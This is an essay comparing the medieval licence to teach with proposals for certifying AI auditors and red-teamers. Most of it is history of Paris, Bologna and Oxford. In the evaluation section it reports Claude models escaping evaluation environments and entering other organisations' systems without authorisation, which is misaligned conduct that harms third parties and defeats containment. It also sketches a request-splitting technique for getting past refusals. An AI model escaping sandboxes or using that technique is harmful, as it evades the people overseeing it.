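# The medieval licence to teach and the certification of AI researchers and safety auditors

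## What a licence to teach was, and what certifying an AI auditor would mean

The *licentia docendi* was a permission to teach that a church officer in medieval Europe granted to a candidate he judged fit. By the twelfth century, a man needed it to run a school in much of western Europe. A university degree developed alongside the licence, and over several centuries that degree became the modern doctorate, which certifies research training. The word "doctorate" comes from *doctor*, Latin for "teacher".

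AI auditors are outside parties who check an AI developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard or a law. They have no licence comparable to the medieval licence to teach, but as with medieval teachers, somebody has to decide who is fit for a job that outsiders cannot easily judge. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops under Pope Alexander III, forbade anyone to sell the licence to teach or to refuse it to a suitable applicant, according to the English text of its canons in *Concilium Lateranum III*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that six AI companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

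It is still undecided who would count as a suitable auditor. The six companies made their promise under an accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the signatories had agreed to independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She has a stake in the answer because she runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, but her description of the gap fits the news reports. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found only broad requirements for the assessments and no mechanism to enforce them. The accord gives nobody the power to approve or reject an auditor, whereas the officers whom the bishops were restraining in 1179 already had that power over teachers.

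### The medieval licence

As the town schools of the late Roman Empire decayed, bishops set up schools at their cathedrals to supply the church with educated clergy. The earliest evidence of these schools comes from a church council at Toledo, in Spain, in 527. Their teachers were called masters, and for a long time they had little to teach beyond the elements of the seven liberal arts, which were grammar, rhetoric, logic, arithmetic, geometry, astronomy and music. A revival of learning in the twelfth century gave masters much more to teach and led to the first universities.

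Each bishop had an officer in charge of schooling. At Paris he was the chancellor of the cathedral; elsewhere he was often called the scholaster. He controlled who could teach within a fixed territory, and during the twelfth century that control became a local monopoly. Some men came into conflict with him by teaching without permission. Some chancellors demanded expensive gifts before granting a licence.

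The masters of Paris had their own guild, an association of people in one trade who decided together who could join and how members should work. The University of Paris began as this guild. A new teacher therefore had to satisfy two authorities. The chancellor gave him the licence, normally on the masters' recommendation. The masters then admitted him to their guild at a ceremony called inception, where he began to teach.

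The licence and the degree were at first different things. Bachelor, master and doctor were ranks that showed a man's seniority within his faculty, while the licence was the church's permission to teach. A man could keep his rank and stop teaching. A master who went on teaching was a *magister regens*, a practising teacher, while one who left for another career usually remained a passive member of the guild for life. Nobody examined him again. The lack of re-examination matters less for a teacher of Latin grammar than it would for someone whose knowledge of AI systems is three years old.

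Licensed masters also had to keep to a syllabus that other people had approved. The Paris statutes of 1215, translated in *Rules of the University*, set out which books masters had to lecture on, including Aristotle's works on logic. They banned lectures on Aristotle's metaphysics and natural philosophy, and on the doctrines of several named thinkers whom the church distrusted.

Masters of certain universities later held the *ius ubique docendi*, the right to teach at any university without a new examination. The habilitation, a later qualification used in Germany and elsewhere, is taken after the doctorate and gives its holder the right to teach at a university. Its existence suggests that the doctorate at some point stopped serving as a teaching licence.

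### Evaluation, red-teaming and auditing

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. People outside the company, and some inside it, examine its models in different ways that news reports tend to treat as the same.

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might give a model fifty exercises in breaking into a practice computer network and count how many it completes. The result is a measurement, and the evaluator needs skill to design the exercises and run them safely. Running them safely is difficult. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of evaluation environments onto the internet and entered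 other organisations' systems without authorisation. A badly run evaluation can therefore do more harm than a badly run lecture, because it can affect people who had no part in it.

Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, a red-teamer might split the request into a dozen harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. One success proves that the model has a weakness, but a week of failures is much weaker evidence that it has none, because a more inventive tester might have succeeded. The value of finding no weaknesses therefore depends heavily on who did the testing.

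Auditing is broader than either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor relies on deep access to non-public information. If a developer claimed that only twenty employees could copy its most capable model, an auditor would check the number by asking for the access records and interviewing staff, and might never type a question into the model.

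Brundage and colleagues insist on this breadth to avoid "abstraction errors", which are wrong conclusions about a whole company drawn from a test of one part of it. A model may pass every evaluation while the company stores it carelessly or uses a riskier model only internally. They argue that a model test can serve as evidence in an audit but cannot replace one.

The White House accord is looser. As Mascellino describes it, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" is to assess whether a company's controls are working, which seems to let a company hire a firm whose main skill is either testing models or inspecting paperwork. Desai argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, and assurance professionals know how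 to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. If she is right, perhaps no one person is a "qualified AI auditor". Brundage and colleagues propose subcontracting and consortia for cases where a single organisation lacks the range of expertise.

### Licence, certification and accreditation

People use these words loosely, and much of the disagreement about AI auditors is hard to follow without separating them.

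A licence is legal permission to do work that is forbidden without it. A surgeon who operates without one breaks the law, however skilled she is. Certification is a statement by a third party that a person, organisation or product meets a standard, and work without it may remain legal. A bookkeeper certified in a software package may get more clients, but bookkeepers without the certificate can still work. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify others. For example, a shop might rely on an accredited laboratory's reports on children's toys without repeating the tests.

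The *licentia docendi* was a licence in this strict sense, at least inside the territory of the officer who granted it. The White House accord creates no such licence. Its pledges are voluntary, and a signatory could hire a firm with no credentials without breaking any rule in the accord. Brundage and colleagues recommend something in between, an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors with graded certifications and endorsements for particular specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could take accreditation away. Their model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets.

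It also matters whether a person, an organisation or an AI system holds the credential, because each goes out of date at a different speed.

The medieval licence to teach was granted to a person for life. This was tolerable because a person's knowledge lasts for years and goes with him when he changes employer. Organisations are less stable. An auditing firm may earn accreditation because of six specialists and lose four of them within months. A rough medieval equivalent of accreditation was the standing of a *studium generale*, a university that took students from every region. A master's right to teach anywhere came to depend on which school he belonged to, as well as on his own learning.

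AI systems change fastest, because developers adjust the model, the software around it changes, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. Some certifiers already allow for such changes. Desai cites a joint scheme from the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC. The scheme combines an established type of controls examination with a certificate for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and it includes new tests every quarter.

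Governments can license a system as well as certify it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, argues that the president has created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" for powerful new models, in which his administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the company may release it. Whether or not that description is fair, it concerns permission for a model and doesn't settle who is fit to examine it.

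These objects of certification are easy to confuse, and a developer has some incentive to let customers confuse them. A certificate for one AI agent is weak evidence about the security of the company that built it. A firm's accreditation does not show that the employees on a particular job were competent. Desai worries about a version of this confusion, in which customers read an audit report as an endorsement of the whole system when the auditor had agreed to a narrow scope and found nothing wrong within it.

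### Permission, competence, character and independence

Whoever issues a credential may be vouching for any of four things about the holder, and need not be vouching for all of them.

The simplest thing a licence gives is permission to do work that others may not do. Permission is no evidence of quality unless the person who grants it also checks something else, and a chancellor who sold licences for gifts was granting permission alone. Requiring a licence also benefits those who already have one, because it keeps competitors out. Guild masters had that interest, and so do modern auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a working auditor wants rules for the trade partly because they would protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them with worse work. That interest is a reason to look closely at the proposed rules, but it does not make the argument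 wrong, since clients who cannot tell good audits from bad ones will tend to buy the cheap ones.

A group of masters could judge a candidate's competence, meaning his knowledge and skill, fairly well because they taught the same books and could listen to him argue. An AI auditor's competence is harder to judge because the methods are new. Examiners cannot sensibly test candidates on a technique that nobody has mastered, and Brundage and colleagues think that the two highest of their four levels of audit are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company under audit.

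Character covers honesty, discretion and conduct. Medieval churchmen had an interest in it because a master shaped future clergy. An AI auditor needs it because the job may involve seeing a company's trained models, security arrangements and internal records, any of which a rival or a foreign government would pay for. Character is hard to examine, so Brundage and colleagues rely partly on arrangements that make it matter less. For example, only a few members of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

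Independence means that the auditor has nothing to gain from a particular answer. Unlike the other requirements, it describes a relationship. The same auditor may be independent of one developer but compromised with another, having helped to design the controls now under review. So an examiner cannot certify it once, as a chancellor could declare a man fit to teach, and somebody has to check it again for each job. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose therefore govern dealings between the parties: auditors would disclose financial ties, companies could not shop around for a friendly auditor, and people who moved between developers and audit firms would wait out a cooling-off period.

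Even honest auditors need such rules. An auditor whose firm depends on one large client may phrase a bad finding gently without quite noticing. Independent auditors also need skill, because without it they may miss the problem.

The medieval licence mainly concerned permission and competence, with some attention to character. Independence from the people whose work he examined was less central to a teacher's job than it is to an auditor's, and this is the most serious obstacle to treating the two credentials as alike. There is no existing school of thought behind the comparison. Brundage and colleagues draw on financial auditing, product-testing laboratories and penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its computers. Those trades are closer to AI auditing than medieval teaching is, but the *licentia docendi* has a much longer record, during which it passed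 through several authorities and came to certify something that its first holders would not have recognised.

That record raises two questions. What changed when a licence to teach became a research degree, and what did people lose or gain? And does the structure of the old licence, in which one authority granted permission and a body of practitioners judged competence, suit people who test AI systems?

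## Who could grant the licence, from the cathedral chancellor to the pope, about 1100 to 1300

At the start of the twelfth century a man could teach in Paris without a licence if he could attract pupils. Southern's *The Schools of Paris and the School of Chartres* describes the years before about 1170 as a time of private enterprise, when the most sought-after teaching was tied to a particular master and moved with him. Students named their masters with pride and often left out the town. One student wrote home from Laon in about 1115 that anyone who wanted to hear the celebrated master Anselm should come quickly, because Anselm might not have time for students much longer.

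The logician Peter Abelard recorded what this freedom allowed. He came to Paris in about 1098 to study under William of Champeaux and soon began drawing away William's pupils. He opened his own school at Melun, moved it closer to the city, and after an illness and several setbacks settled on Mont Sainte-Geneviève, a hill on the south bank of the Seine, where he said he was laying siege to Paris. At one point the master who then held William's old school offered it to Abelard. William objected and used his influence as an archdeacon, but Southern points out that Abelard's account never mentions a chancellor.

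That is an argument from silence, and Abelard liked to present his life as a series of personal contests. Still, he did report an official obstacle when he met one at Laon. He lectured there in competition with Anselm, who controlled the town's teaching on behalf of the cathedral, and left after Anselm forbade the lectures.

The chancellor of Notre-Dame gained control of the schools gradually. Greule (2025), in *Die Pariser Schulen im langen 12. Jahrhundert*, finds that at the start of the twelfth century the chancellor looked after the cathedral's letters and library while a separate officer ran its school. From 1126 the chancellor Algrin brought the cathedral's schools under his own control, and by the middle of the century the chancellor was granting permission to teach throughout the diocese of Paris. He had no authority on Mont Sainte-Geneviève, where the abbey had its own jurisdiction.

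Southern describes the opposite sequence, in which the cathedral's old monopoly on teaching broke down early in the twelfth century because Paris outgrew it. The city had at least 25,000 people by 1215, and the cathedral's own canons, the clergy who served it, had long been renting rooms to independent masters. At Chartres, which stayed small, the chancellor was still enforcing his monopoly in the fourteenth century. Whichever account is right, by about 1170 the chancellor of Paris could charge teachers but not keep them out of the city.

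Little is known about how the officer chose whom to license. The twelfth-century documents are terse, as Verger notes in *Les ambiguïtés de la licentia docendi*, and do not show whether the officer examined the candidate, what standard he applied or whether a licence ever expired.

### Selling and withholding

A later commentator on church law, Vincentius Hispanus, wrote that the chancellor of Paris demanded one mark, about half a pound of silver, from every teacher. Other people who controlled schools also treated them as property. When Henry I of England founded a priory at Dunstable in the early 1130s, he gave its canons the town's market and its schools in the same charter. Southern compares the right to open a schoolroom with the right to set up a stall. A chancellor who sold licences for a fee was collecting rent, which a master could pay whether or not he knew logic.

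A cathedral could gain as much by refusing a licence as by charging for one. Greule describes bishops who tried to withhold permission from masters at rival monastic and collegiate schools, so the man judging a teacher's fitness might also lose pupils to him. At Reims, between about 1117 and 1120, a private tutor named Walter of Mortagne began to dispute the opinions of the cathedral's master, Alberic, and to gather pupils of his own. Alberic drove him out of the town. Walter was not incompetent, since he later became bishop of Laon.

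Pope Alexander III forbade the sale of licences in about 1170, but on 29 October 1174 he allowed the chancellor of Paris, Peter Comestor, to go on charging a moderate fee. This concession came more than four years before the council's ban of 1179, and the text of that ban makes no exception for Paris. Greule reports a suggestion that Alexander needed Comestor's goodwill because the pope wanted to condemn a doctrine about Christ that Comestor's teacher had taught. The concession lasted only for Comestor's time in office, though at least one historian suspects that his successors went on charging.

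The council's rule is canon 18, which begins with money for teachers. According to the text in *Concilium Lateranum III*, every cathedral had to give a master a benefice, meaning a church post with an income, so that he could teach the clergy of that church and poor scholars. The bishops then tried to stop licensing officers from profiting from licences. The first clause, "Let no one demand any money for a licence to teach", banned open sale. The next forbade anyone to seek anything from teachers "under cover of some custom", which covered officers who charged no fee but expected the usual gift. A third forbade officers to stop anyone from teaching who was suitable and had asked for a licence. Without this clause, an officer could still have withheld a licence until the candidate offered him something.

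An offender was to lose his own benefice. The penalty was well chosen, since a chancellor lived on such a post. The bishops added that a man who sold licences out of self-interest did not deserve the fruit of his labour. The compilers of church law also took the offence seriously. Lefebvre-Teillard (2024), in *La constitution Super specula(m) d'Honorius III, texte et contexte*, points out that they placed the canon in the book on crimes and punishments.

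The bishops did not say what made a teacher suitable, and they left the judgement to the same officers who had profited from refusing people. A pope could not easily make those officers obey. Summerlin, in *The Canons of the Third Lateran Council of 1179*, argues that twelfth-century popes lacked the resources to force a policy on any cleric or lord and depended on local co-operation and compromise. In 1215 another council repeated the order that cathedrals support a master, which Lefebvre-Teillard takes as a sign that few had obeyed the first order. The custom of paying for the licence also persisted in Paris, where it came up again in a dispute of 1212.

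### The masters against the chancellor

By about 1208 the masters of Paris were binding themselves to one another by oath. They had first complained about the price of the licence, but soon they were also disputing the chancellor's refusals to grant it. A conflict with the chancellor John of Candelles began in January 1212 and ended in August 1213 with a compromise that Pope Innocent III had encouraged.

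Under the settlement, the chancellor of Paris could no longer refuse a licence to a candidate in theology or law whom a majority of the masters lecturing in that subject found *idoneus*, "suitable". The council of 1179 had set the same test but named only the licensing officer to apply it. The chancellor could also no longer demand an oath or a payment from the people he licensed.

The settlement let the masters force the chancellor to license a candidate, but not to refuse one. According to Verger, the chancellor could still, at least at first, license people on his own initiative if he judged them worthy in good faith, especially in arts and medicine. The masters could keep such people out of their guild, because the chancellor had no power over inception, the ceremony that admitted new members. A man with only a licence could teach outside the university, but few graduates wanted to work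 there. Verger doubts, though, that the masters could often turn away a licensed candidate who could pay for the ceremony.

Philip the Chancellor, a theologian and poet who took office in 1217, soon tested the arrangement by refusing a licence in theology to a master called Matthew of Scotland. Matthew complained to Pope Honorius III, who appointed three Paris doctors to examine him and, if they found him suitable, to tell the chancellor to license him. A rejected candidate therefore had a form of appeal, heard by experts in his subject, but he had to send to Rome to get it.

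A worse quarrel broke out in February 1219, while the bishop of Paris was away on crusade. Philip and the bishop's other deputies published a sentence of excommunication (exclusion from the sacraments) against masters and students who formed sworn associations. They said an earlier bishop had issued it. The masters asked to see the document but never received it, and the nineteenth-century editors of the university's records doubted that it had existed.

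The masters appealed to Pope Honorius, and the arts masters took up a collection to pay for a messenger to Rome. The deputies excommunicated them a second time for collecting the money. This happened just before Lent, so the masters risked missing communion at Easter, and they stopped teaching. Honorius forbade any further general excommunications of this kind without papal consent and ordered Philip to come and explain himself. Philip reached the papal court at Viterbo in October, and nobody appeared there to accuse him.

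That November Honorius banned the teaching of Roman law in Paris. Philip, as chancellor, could no longer pick and choose among law teachers, and he had preached against students who preferred law to scripture. Lefebvre-Teillard thinks it possible that he used his visit to argue for the ban.

In 1229 the masters left Paris after several students were killed in a street conflict with the authorities. In April 1231 Pope Gregory IX issued *Parens Scientiarum*, a bull (a formal papal letter) that settled the terms on which the university would work, beginning with the licence.

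The chancellor had once demanded oaths from teachers, but now he had to swear one when he took office. Before two masters representing the university, he promised to admit only suitable men as professors of theology and canon law (the law of the church), and to reject the unworthy "without respect to persons or nations". When a candidate asked for a licence, the chancellor had to spend three months asking every master of theology then in the city, and other honest and learned men, about the candidate's life, knowledge, ability and prospects. The masters had to answer truthfully, and the chancellor swore not to reveal their advice in any way that would harm them. He could not take an oath, a pledge or a payment from the candidate.

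After the inquiries, the chancellor still decided whether to grant or deny the licence, according to his conscience and as seemed "fitting and expedient". On paper, this gave the masters less power than they had won in 1213, when a majority of them could bind the chancellor. In medicine and arts, Gregory IX asked the chancellor only to examine candidates in good faith and admit the worthy.

The masters gained more from other parts of the bull. They could make their own rules about lectures and disputations, and expel anyone who broke them. They could also stop lecturing if somebody injured one of them and fifteen days passed without redress. The bull did not let them stop over a refused licence, but they had recently emptied the schools of Paris, and a chancellor who ignored their advice might provoke them to do it again.

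### Two acts by different people

Judging a candidate and permitting him to teach had become separate acts, though the masters and the chancellor each sometimes tried to do both. During the walkout of 1229, and again in quarrels of 1275 and 1284 to 1286, the masters granted licences on their own authority. Verger finds that these licences had no legal force and that the church later had to confirm or cancel them. In 1292 the arts faculty boycotted the chancellor's examinations but did not try to issue its own licences.

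Several chancellors rejected candidates whom the masters had passed, or licensed others whom the masters had failed. Some tried to bring back the fee and the personal oath, or packed the examining panel with their friends. None of these attempts lasted. In about 1400 the chancellor Jean Gerson complained that he had to promote men he considered ignorant and immoral, sometimes ahead of better ones.

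According to Verger, the masters wanted to keep a chancellor because only he could give the licence legal value, and so make it useful to its holder in the world outside. The masters knew who was learned, but a bishop in another country had no reason to trust a dozen teachers he had never heard of. So they limited the chancellor's power instead, adding examination rules until he had little room to interfere and encouraging a rival chancellor at Sainte-Geneviève. The rival was granting licences by 1222, and a candidate who disliked his chances at Notre-Dame could sometimes go there.

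### Archdeacons, bishops and an emperor

The officer who granted the licence varied from place to place, and so did his distance from the people who judged the candidates.

At Bologna, the leading law school in Europe, the masters had taught without real supervision. On 28 June 1219 Honorius III gave the archdeacon of the cathedral the power to license teachers there, complaining that men with too little learning were becoming masters. The doctors of law went on examining the candidates, and the archdeacon conferred the licence. Many of these lawyers were laymen with no obvious reason to want a clergyman to confer it. Verger suggests that they accepted him because they could not previously grant degrees with any official standing. Despite canon 18, later statutes at Bologna gave the archdeacon a fee for each examination.

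In August 1220 a papal legate, or envoy, made a similar rule for the medical school at Montpellier. Nobody could teach medicine publicly there until the local bishop, sitting with some of the practising masters, had examined and approved him. The rule exempted anyone who had already taught at Montpellier, a concession that modern licensing laws often make to existing practitioners.

Oxford's masters eventually got a chancellor of their own. In 1209 the town authorities hanged two clerks, and the masters dispersed in protest. A papal legate's settlement of 1214 mentioned a chancellor whom the bishop of Lincoln would appoint over the scholars. The bishop was slow to appoint one. Lawrence explains in *The Origins of the Chancellorship at Oxford* that Lincoln already had a chancellor, and that there was no precedent for a second one presiding over a distant body of scholars. The bishop would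 not let Robert Grosseteste, who headed the Oxford schools, use any title grander than master of the schools.

He had given way by the summer of 1216. In theory the chancellor ruled Oxford's scholars on the bishop's behalf, but Lawrence calls him "the agent and symbol of the university's corporate autonomy". The masters, whose candidates he licensed, chose him from among themselves, and the bishop confirmed their choice. But an ambitious chancellor also had good reason to keep the church's favour. Lawrence followed the later careers of twenty-eight chancellors from before 1300, and found that twenty-five went on to hold a paid cathedral post and nine became bishops.

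Secular rulers could use the same division of labour. In 1231 the emperor Frederick II issued a law code for his kingdom of Sicily, which included southern Italy. It required anyone who wanted to practise medicine to pass a public examination by the masters of Salerno, a town famous for its medical teaching. The candidate then took letters about his learning and trustworthiness to the emperor or his deputy, who granted the licence. An unlicensed practitioner risked a year in prison and the loss of his goods.

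Further rules, usually dated to about 1240, required three years of logic, five years of medicine and a year's practice under an experienced physician. They also forbade physicians to go into business with apothecaries, who sold the drugs that physicians prescribed.

Unlike the chancellors, who licensed teaching, Frederick was licensing treatment, where incompetence could do more harm than waste a student's time. A bad physician could kill a patient who could not judge him beforehand. The ban on partnerships with apothecaries also dealt with a danger that the Paris rules on teachers hardly touched, that a competent man might give bad advice because he made money from it. This conflict of interest makes the Sicilian physician a closer parallel to an auditor than the Paris master is.

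### The ijaza

In the Islamic world, a scholar received permission to teach from his own teacher, not from an official. This permission, called an *ijaza*, often allowed him to pass on a particular book the two had studied together. A fuller form allowed him to teach law and issue legal opinions. Even at a madrasa, a college for the study of Islamic law, the ijaza came from the teacher rather than the college. Its value depended on the teacher's reputation, and a serious student might collect ijazas from many teachers.

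Historians disagree about whether the European licence derived from the Islamic ijaza. George Makdisi, a historian of Islamic education, argued in *The Rise of Colleges* (1981) that it did, because the ijaza was older and also authorised its holder to teach, and because he could find no convincing precedent for the licence in earlier Christian practice. The sociologist Toby Huff objected in *The Rise of Early Modern Science* (1993) that the likeness was superficial, because European masters examined candidates as a legal body while an ijaza was the personal act of one scholar.

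The case for borrowing rests more on resemblance and dates than on any document showing a French bishop copying an Islamic practice. Verger gives a simpler explanation, in which private schools grew up around the cathedrals of northern France and the officers who ran the cathedral schools claimed the right to authorise them. Influence from abroad remains possible, but this explanation doesn't require it. The closest European parallel to the ijaza was perhaps in the Paris of Abelard's youth, when a student's main credential was his master's name. The licence replaced that with the approval of an office, which continued after its holder died.

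### A licence for all of Christendom

As the bishop's officer, the chancellor of Paris could permit teaching only in the bishop's diocese. In the early thirteenth century, he and his counterparts at other universities came to act on the pope's behalf. A licence in the pope's name was valid wherever people accepted the pope's authority, and this was the basis of the *ius ubique docendi*, the right to teach anywhere.

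Verger finds the first formal statement of this right in a papal letter to the university of Toulouse, dated 30 April 1233. Toulouse was a new university in a region where the church had recently fought a crusade against heretics, and the promise of a degree valid everywhere would have helped it attract students. Older universities had held the right by custom and later wanted it in writing. Pope Nicholas IV confirmed it for Bologna in 1291 and for Paris in 1292. The bishop of Lincoln and two English kings requested it for Oxford five times between 1296 and 1321 without success, although Cambridge, a much more modest university, received it in 1318. Verger finds the refusals hard to explain.

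Because the licence was now papal, a pope could also grant it himself. From 1218 popes sometimes ordered the chancellor to license a named man, most often a monk or friar in theology. Thomas Aquinas was one of them, in 1256. The masters probably disliked this, but they did not dare to protest, since their university held its privileges from the pope and many of them lived on church incomes that he provided. A pope could also suspend licensing, as Boniface VIII did throughout France in August 1303, at the height of his quarrel with King Philip IV. Until his successor lifted the suspension the following April, candidates who had no part in the quarrel could not qualify.

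Popes had trouble making universities accept one another's graduates. The *ius ubique docendi* was supposed to spare a master any new examination, but Verger lists Paris, Oxford, Bologna, Montpellier, Orléans and Angers among the universities that refused to recognise outside licences and doctorates automatically. A newcomer could face another examination or be refused admission. Universities were often reluctant to accept even men whom the pope had licensed personally. In 1311 the statutes of Toulouse, the first university to have the right in writing, barred its chancellor from validating an outside licence unless the doctors of the faculty agreed. That clause was probably aimed at the much less valuable licences granted by bishops in towns without a university.

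The masters could do this because the pope's grant covered permission to teach, while each guild still decided whom to admit. They had some good reasons for caution, since standards varied and a stranger's examiners might have been lenient. They also stood to gain from limiting competition for students and fees. A rejected master could not easily prove which motive lay behind the refusal.

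## How a candidate earned the licence, 1215 to 1500

The Paris masters did not need to trust strangers, because they had usually watched their own candidates for years. In August 1215 Robert de Courçon, a cardinal whom the pope had sent to reform the schools of Paris, ruled that nobody could teach arts there until he had heard lectures for at least six years. The candidate also had to be free of "infamy", meaning a serious stain on his reputation, and to pass the examination that the masters and the chancellor had agreed on. He had to promise to teach for at least two years unless he had a good reason for stopping.

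Robert also set a minimum age of twenty. *Statute of the University of Paris (1215)* gives that age, but *Rules of the University of Paris, 1215* gives twenty-one. The Latin, which Lafleur (1998) prints in *Transformations et permanences dans le programme des études*, forbids anyone to lecture *citra vicesimum primum etatis sue annum*, "before the twenty-first year of his age". A person's first year ends on the first birthday, so the twenty-first year begins on the twentieth birthday.

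Theologians had to wait much longer. Robert required them to study for at least eight years and to attend theology lectures for five years before lecturing in public. They also had to have reached their thirty-fifth year, which by the same reckoning means age thirty-four.

### From first lecture to licence at Paris

Suppose a fourteen-year-old English boy arrived in Paris in the autumn of 1246. He needed a master at once, because Robert's statutes required every scholar to have one. For the next few years he mostly listened to lectures. In an ordinary lecture, usually held in the morning, a master read out part of a set book and explained it in detail. Cursory lectures, often given by senior students, covered the text faster.

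The arts masters belonged to four regional groups called nations. In early 1252 the English nation adopted rules for "determination", a series of public disputations in Lent by which a student became a bachelor. Lafleur points out that at least one historian has mistaken these for the rules of the licence, which came later. A candidate for determination had to be at least nineteen and to have studied arts for four or five years. He had to have heard each book a set number of times, which for Aristotle's *Categories* was at least twice in ordinary lectures and once in a cursory one. He also had to have attended the masters' disputations and answered questions in class for two years.

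The proctor, who headed the nation, picked two men to choose the examiners. They swore on the Bible to choose three strict masters "less susceptible to prayer or bribe". The three then swore to fail the unworthy, and none of them could examine alone. The candidate and his master had to give security that they would not lobby the examiners, and that they would not insult or threaten them if he failed, presumably because the masters had seen all of this happen.

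The rules also let the nation excuse a candidate who was short of the required years or books if the examiners found that he knew enough. So the required time was partly a stand-in for knowledge.

In Lent of 1252 the English student, now nineteen, took over a schoolroom and defended positions against opponents day after day until the middle of the season. A large audience mattered, so some students' friends ran into the street and dragged passers-by inside. In a lawsuit of 1283 the university argued that archdeacons and other great men came to these disputations, and that students used to obtain church posts by meeting them there.

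He was now a bachelor. He still attended his master's lectures, but he also gave cursory lectures and promised to answer questions in disputations for a full year. Then he could take the chancellor's examination.

Robert of Sorbon, who founded the college later called the Sorbonne, described this examination in a sermon of about 1270. If the chancellor examined a man on a book, the candidate had only to give a satisfactory account of seven or eight lectures on it. If he answered three questions out of four well, he passed. The chancellor left some candidates to other masters. Robert was making a religious point and may have simplified the rules, but his audience of scholars knew the examination and would have noticed a gross error.

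Candidates could prepare for the examination with introductions to philosophy and student guides written by Paris arts masters. Lafleur counts about thirty that survive, nearly half of them still unpublished. One of their purposes was to give licence candidates an overview of the subjects on which examiners might question them. Some guides also note which books were officially required.

The examiners tested a candidate's knowledge of set texts and his ability to argue from them aloud. He did not have to discover anything. This made him fairly easy to judge, since his examiners had taught the same books for years and broadly agreed on what a good answer was. By 1366, an arts candidate also had to show that he had argued in two disputations, by bringing the chancellor notes from the masters who held them.

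The chancellor licensed successful candidates in groups, listing their names in order of merit. They knelt before him, and he gave them authority in the name of the Trinity to teach in Paris and everywhere else. Powerful people even lobbied for their relatives to be ranked higher, and in 1384 a chancellor counted their pleas among the heaviest burdens of his office.

An arts master who went on to theology became a student again. Under the rules of 1366, he had to bring a Bible to class for his first four years, and a copy of the *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook, to the first four years of lectures on it. When he lectured on the *Sentences* himself, he could carry brief notes but not read his question from a manuscript. He then had to remain at the university for a customary period so that the masters could test his learning, character and way of life "more certainly". According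 to a translator's note in the *Statute of the University of Paris (1215)*, the original eight years of study eventually became fourteen.

### Inception and the first class

The licence gave the English student the church's permission to teach but did not yet make him a master. He commonly waited about half a year for inception, which required his nation's consent. Under a second set of rules from 1252, which Lafleur quotes in Latin, the nation was disgraced if it put forward a man who had a bad name, had not completed six years, or was unknown because he had visited none of the masters' lectures or disputations. Anyone who tried to get round these rules, for himself or a friend, was to be excluded from the nation's company in all academic business.

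On the evening before the ceremony, the candidate took part in a solemn disputation called his vespers. The next day he swore his oaths, if he had not already done so, and an established master seated him in the teacher's chair. He received a book, a cap and a kiss, and then gave his first lecture or disputation as a master. Afterwards he paid for a banquet.

*The Medieval Universities*, a chapter of the *Cambridge Medieval History*, traces this ceremony to two ideas. In Roman law, a man did not fully hold an office until he had performed its duties, so a candidate had to teach to become a master. In the guilds, an existing member admitted a new one in front of the rest. The chapter also suggests a more mundane origin, that the masters wanted to drink a new colleague's health at his expense.

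Inception gave the masters a veto to set beside the chancellor's, though neither side could use its veto freely.

The new master swore to obey the arts faculty, its head, the rector, and his own nation. He also made dozens of specific promises, which fill two folio pages in a seventeenth-century history of the university. Many concerned ordinary guild matters, such as what a master wore when he lectured and whose funerals he attended. New masters of theology and canon law also swore to tell the chancellor the truth about future candidates.

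Some oaths concerned doctrine. In 1497 the theologians of Paris began requiring degree candidates to swear to defend the Immaculate Conception, the belief that Mary was conceived without original sin. Many Dominican friars rejected this belief, and the church did not make it binding on all Catholics until 1854. The oath could therefore exclude a competent theologian for holding an opinion that the church still permitted.

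After inception, a new arts master disputed for forty days in succession and then began the teaching he had promised. If the English student incepted late in 1253, he was still serving his two years when the arts masters fixed the pace of lectures in March 1255, because some of them had been rushing through the books. Under the new timetable, a master who began Aristotle's *Physics* on 1 October could not finish it before 24 June, though he could take half the time if he taught no other book alongside it. Anyone who broke the rules could lose his right to lecture for a year.

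The *Physics* and the *Metaphysics* were on the list, although Robert de Courçon had banned lectures on both forty years earlier. Lafleur writes that by 1255 the arts faculty had become "a real Aristotle's Faculty". A man who had earned his licence in 1215 could still teach there, even if he had not learned the new books.

### The friars who refused to swear

In 1253 the masters of Paris expelled the Dominican professors of theology for refusing to swear an oath. They gave their side in a letter of February 1254 to bishops, clergy and scholars, which survives in *Rules of the University of Paris, 1215*. The letter is partisan, but in it the masters are unusually open about what they wanted to protect.

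The Dominicans had taken their first chair in theology during the walkout of 1229, when most of the masters were away and could not object, and later added a second. The masters estimated that Paris had enough students for only twelve chairs. The cathedral canons held three, and six religious orders had colleges in the city. If each order kept one chair, at most three would remain for other clergy from all over Europe. If each took two, as the Dominicans had, the orders and the canons would need fifteen. The masters therefore limited every order to one chair, and the Dominicans resisted.

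Soon after Lent in 1253, the city police killed and imprisoned some scholars. The masters stopped lecturing and agreed to seek justice together. The Dominicans would join them only if the university guaranteed their two chairs for ever. According to the letter, this held up the agreement for seven weeks. To prevent another such delay, the masters required every new member of their guild to swear to keep its statutes and to join in its lawful common actions.

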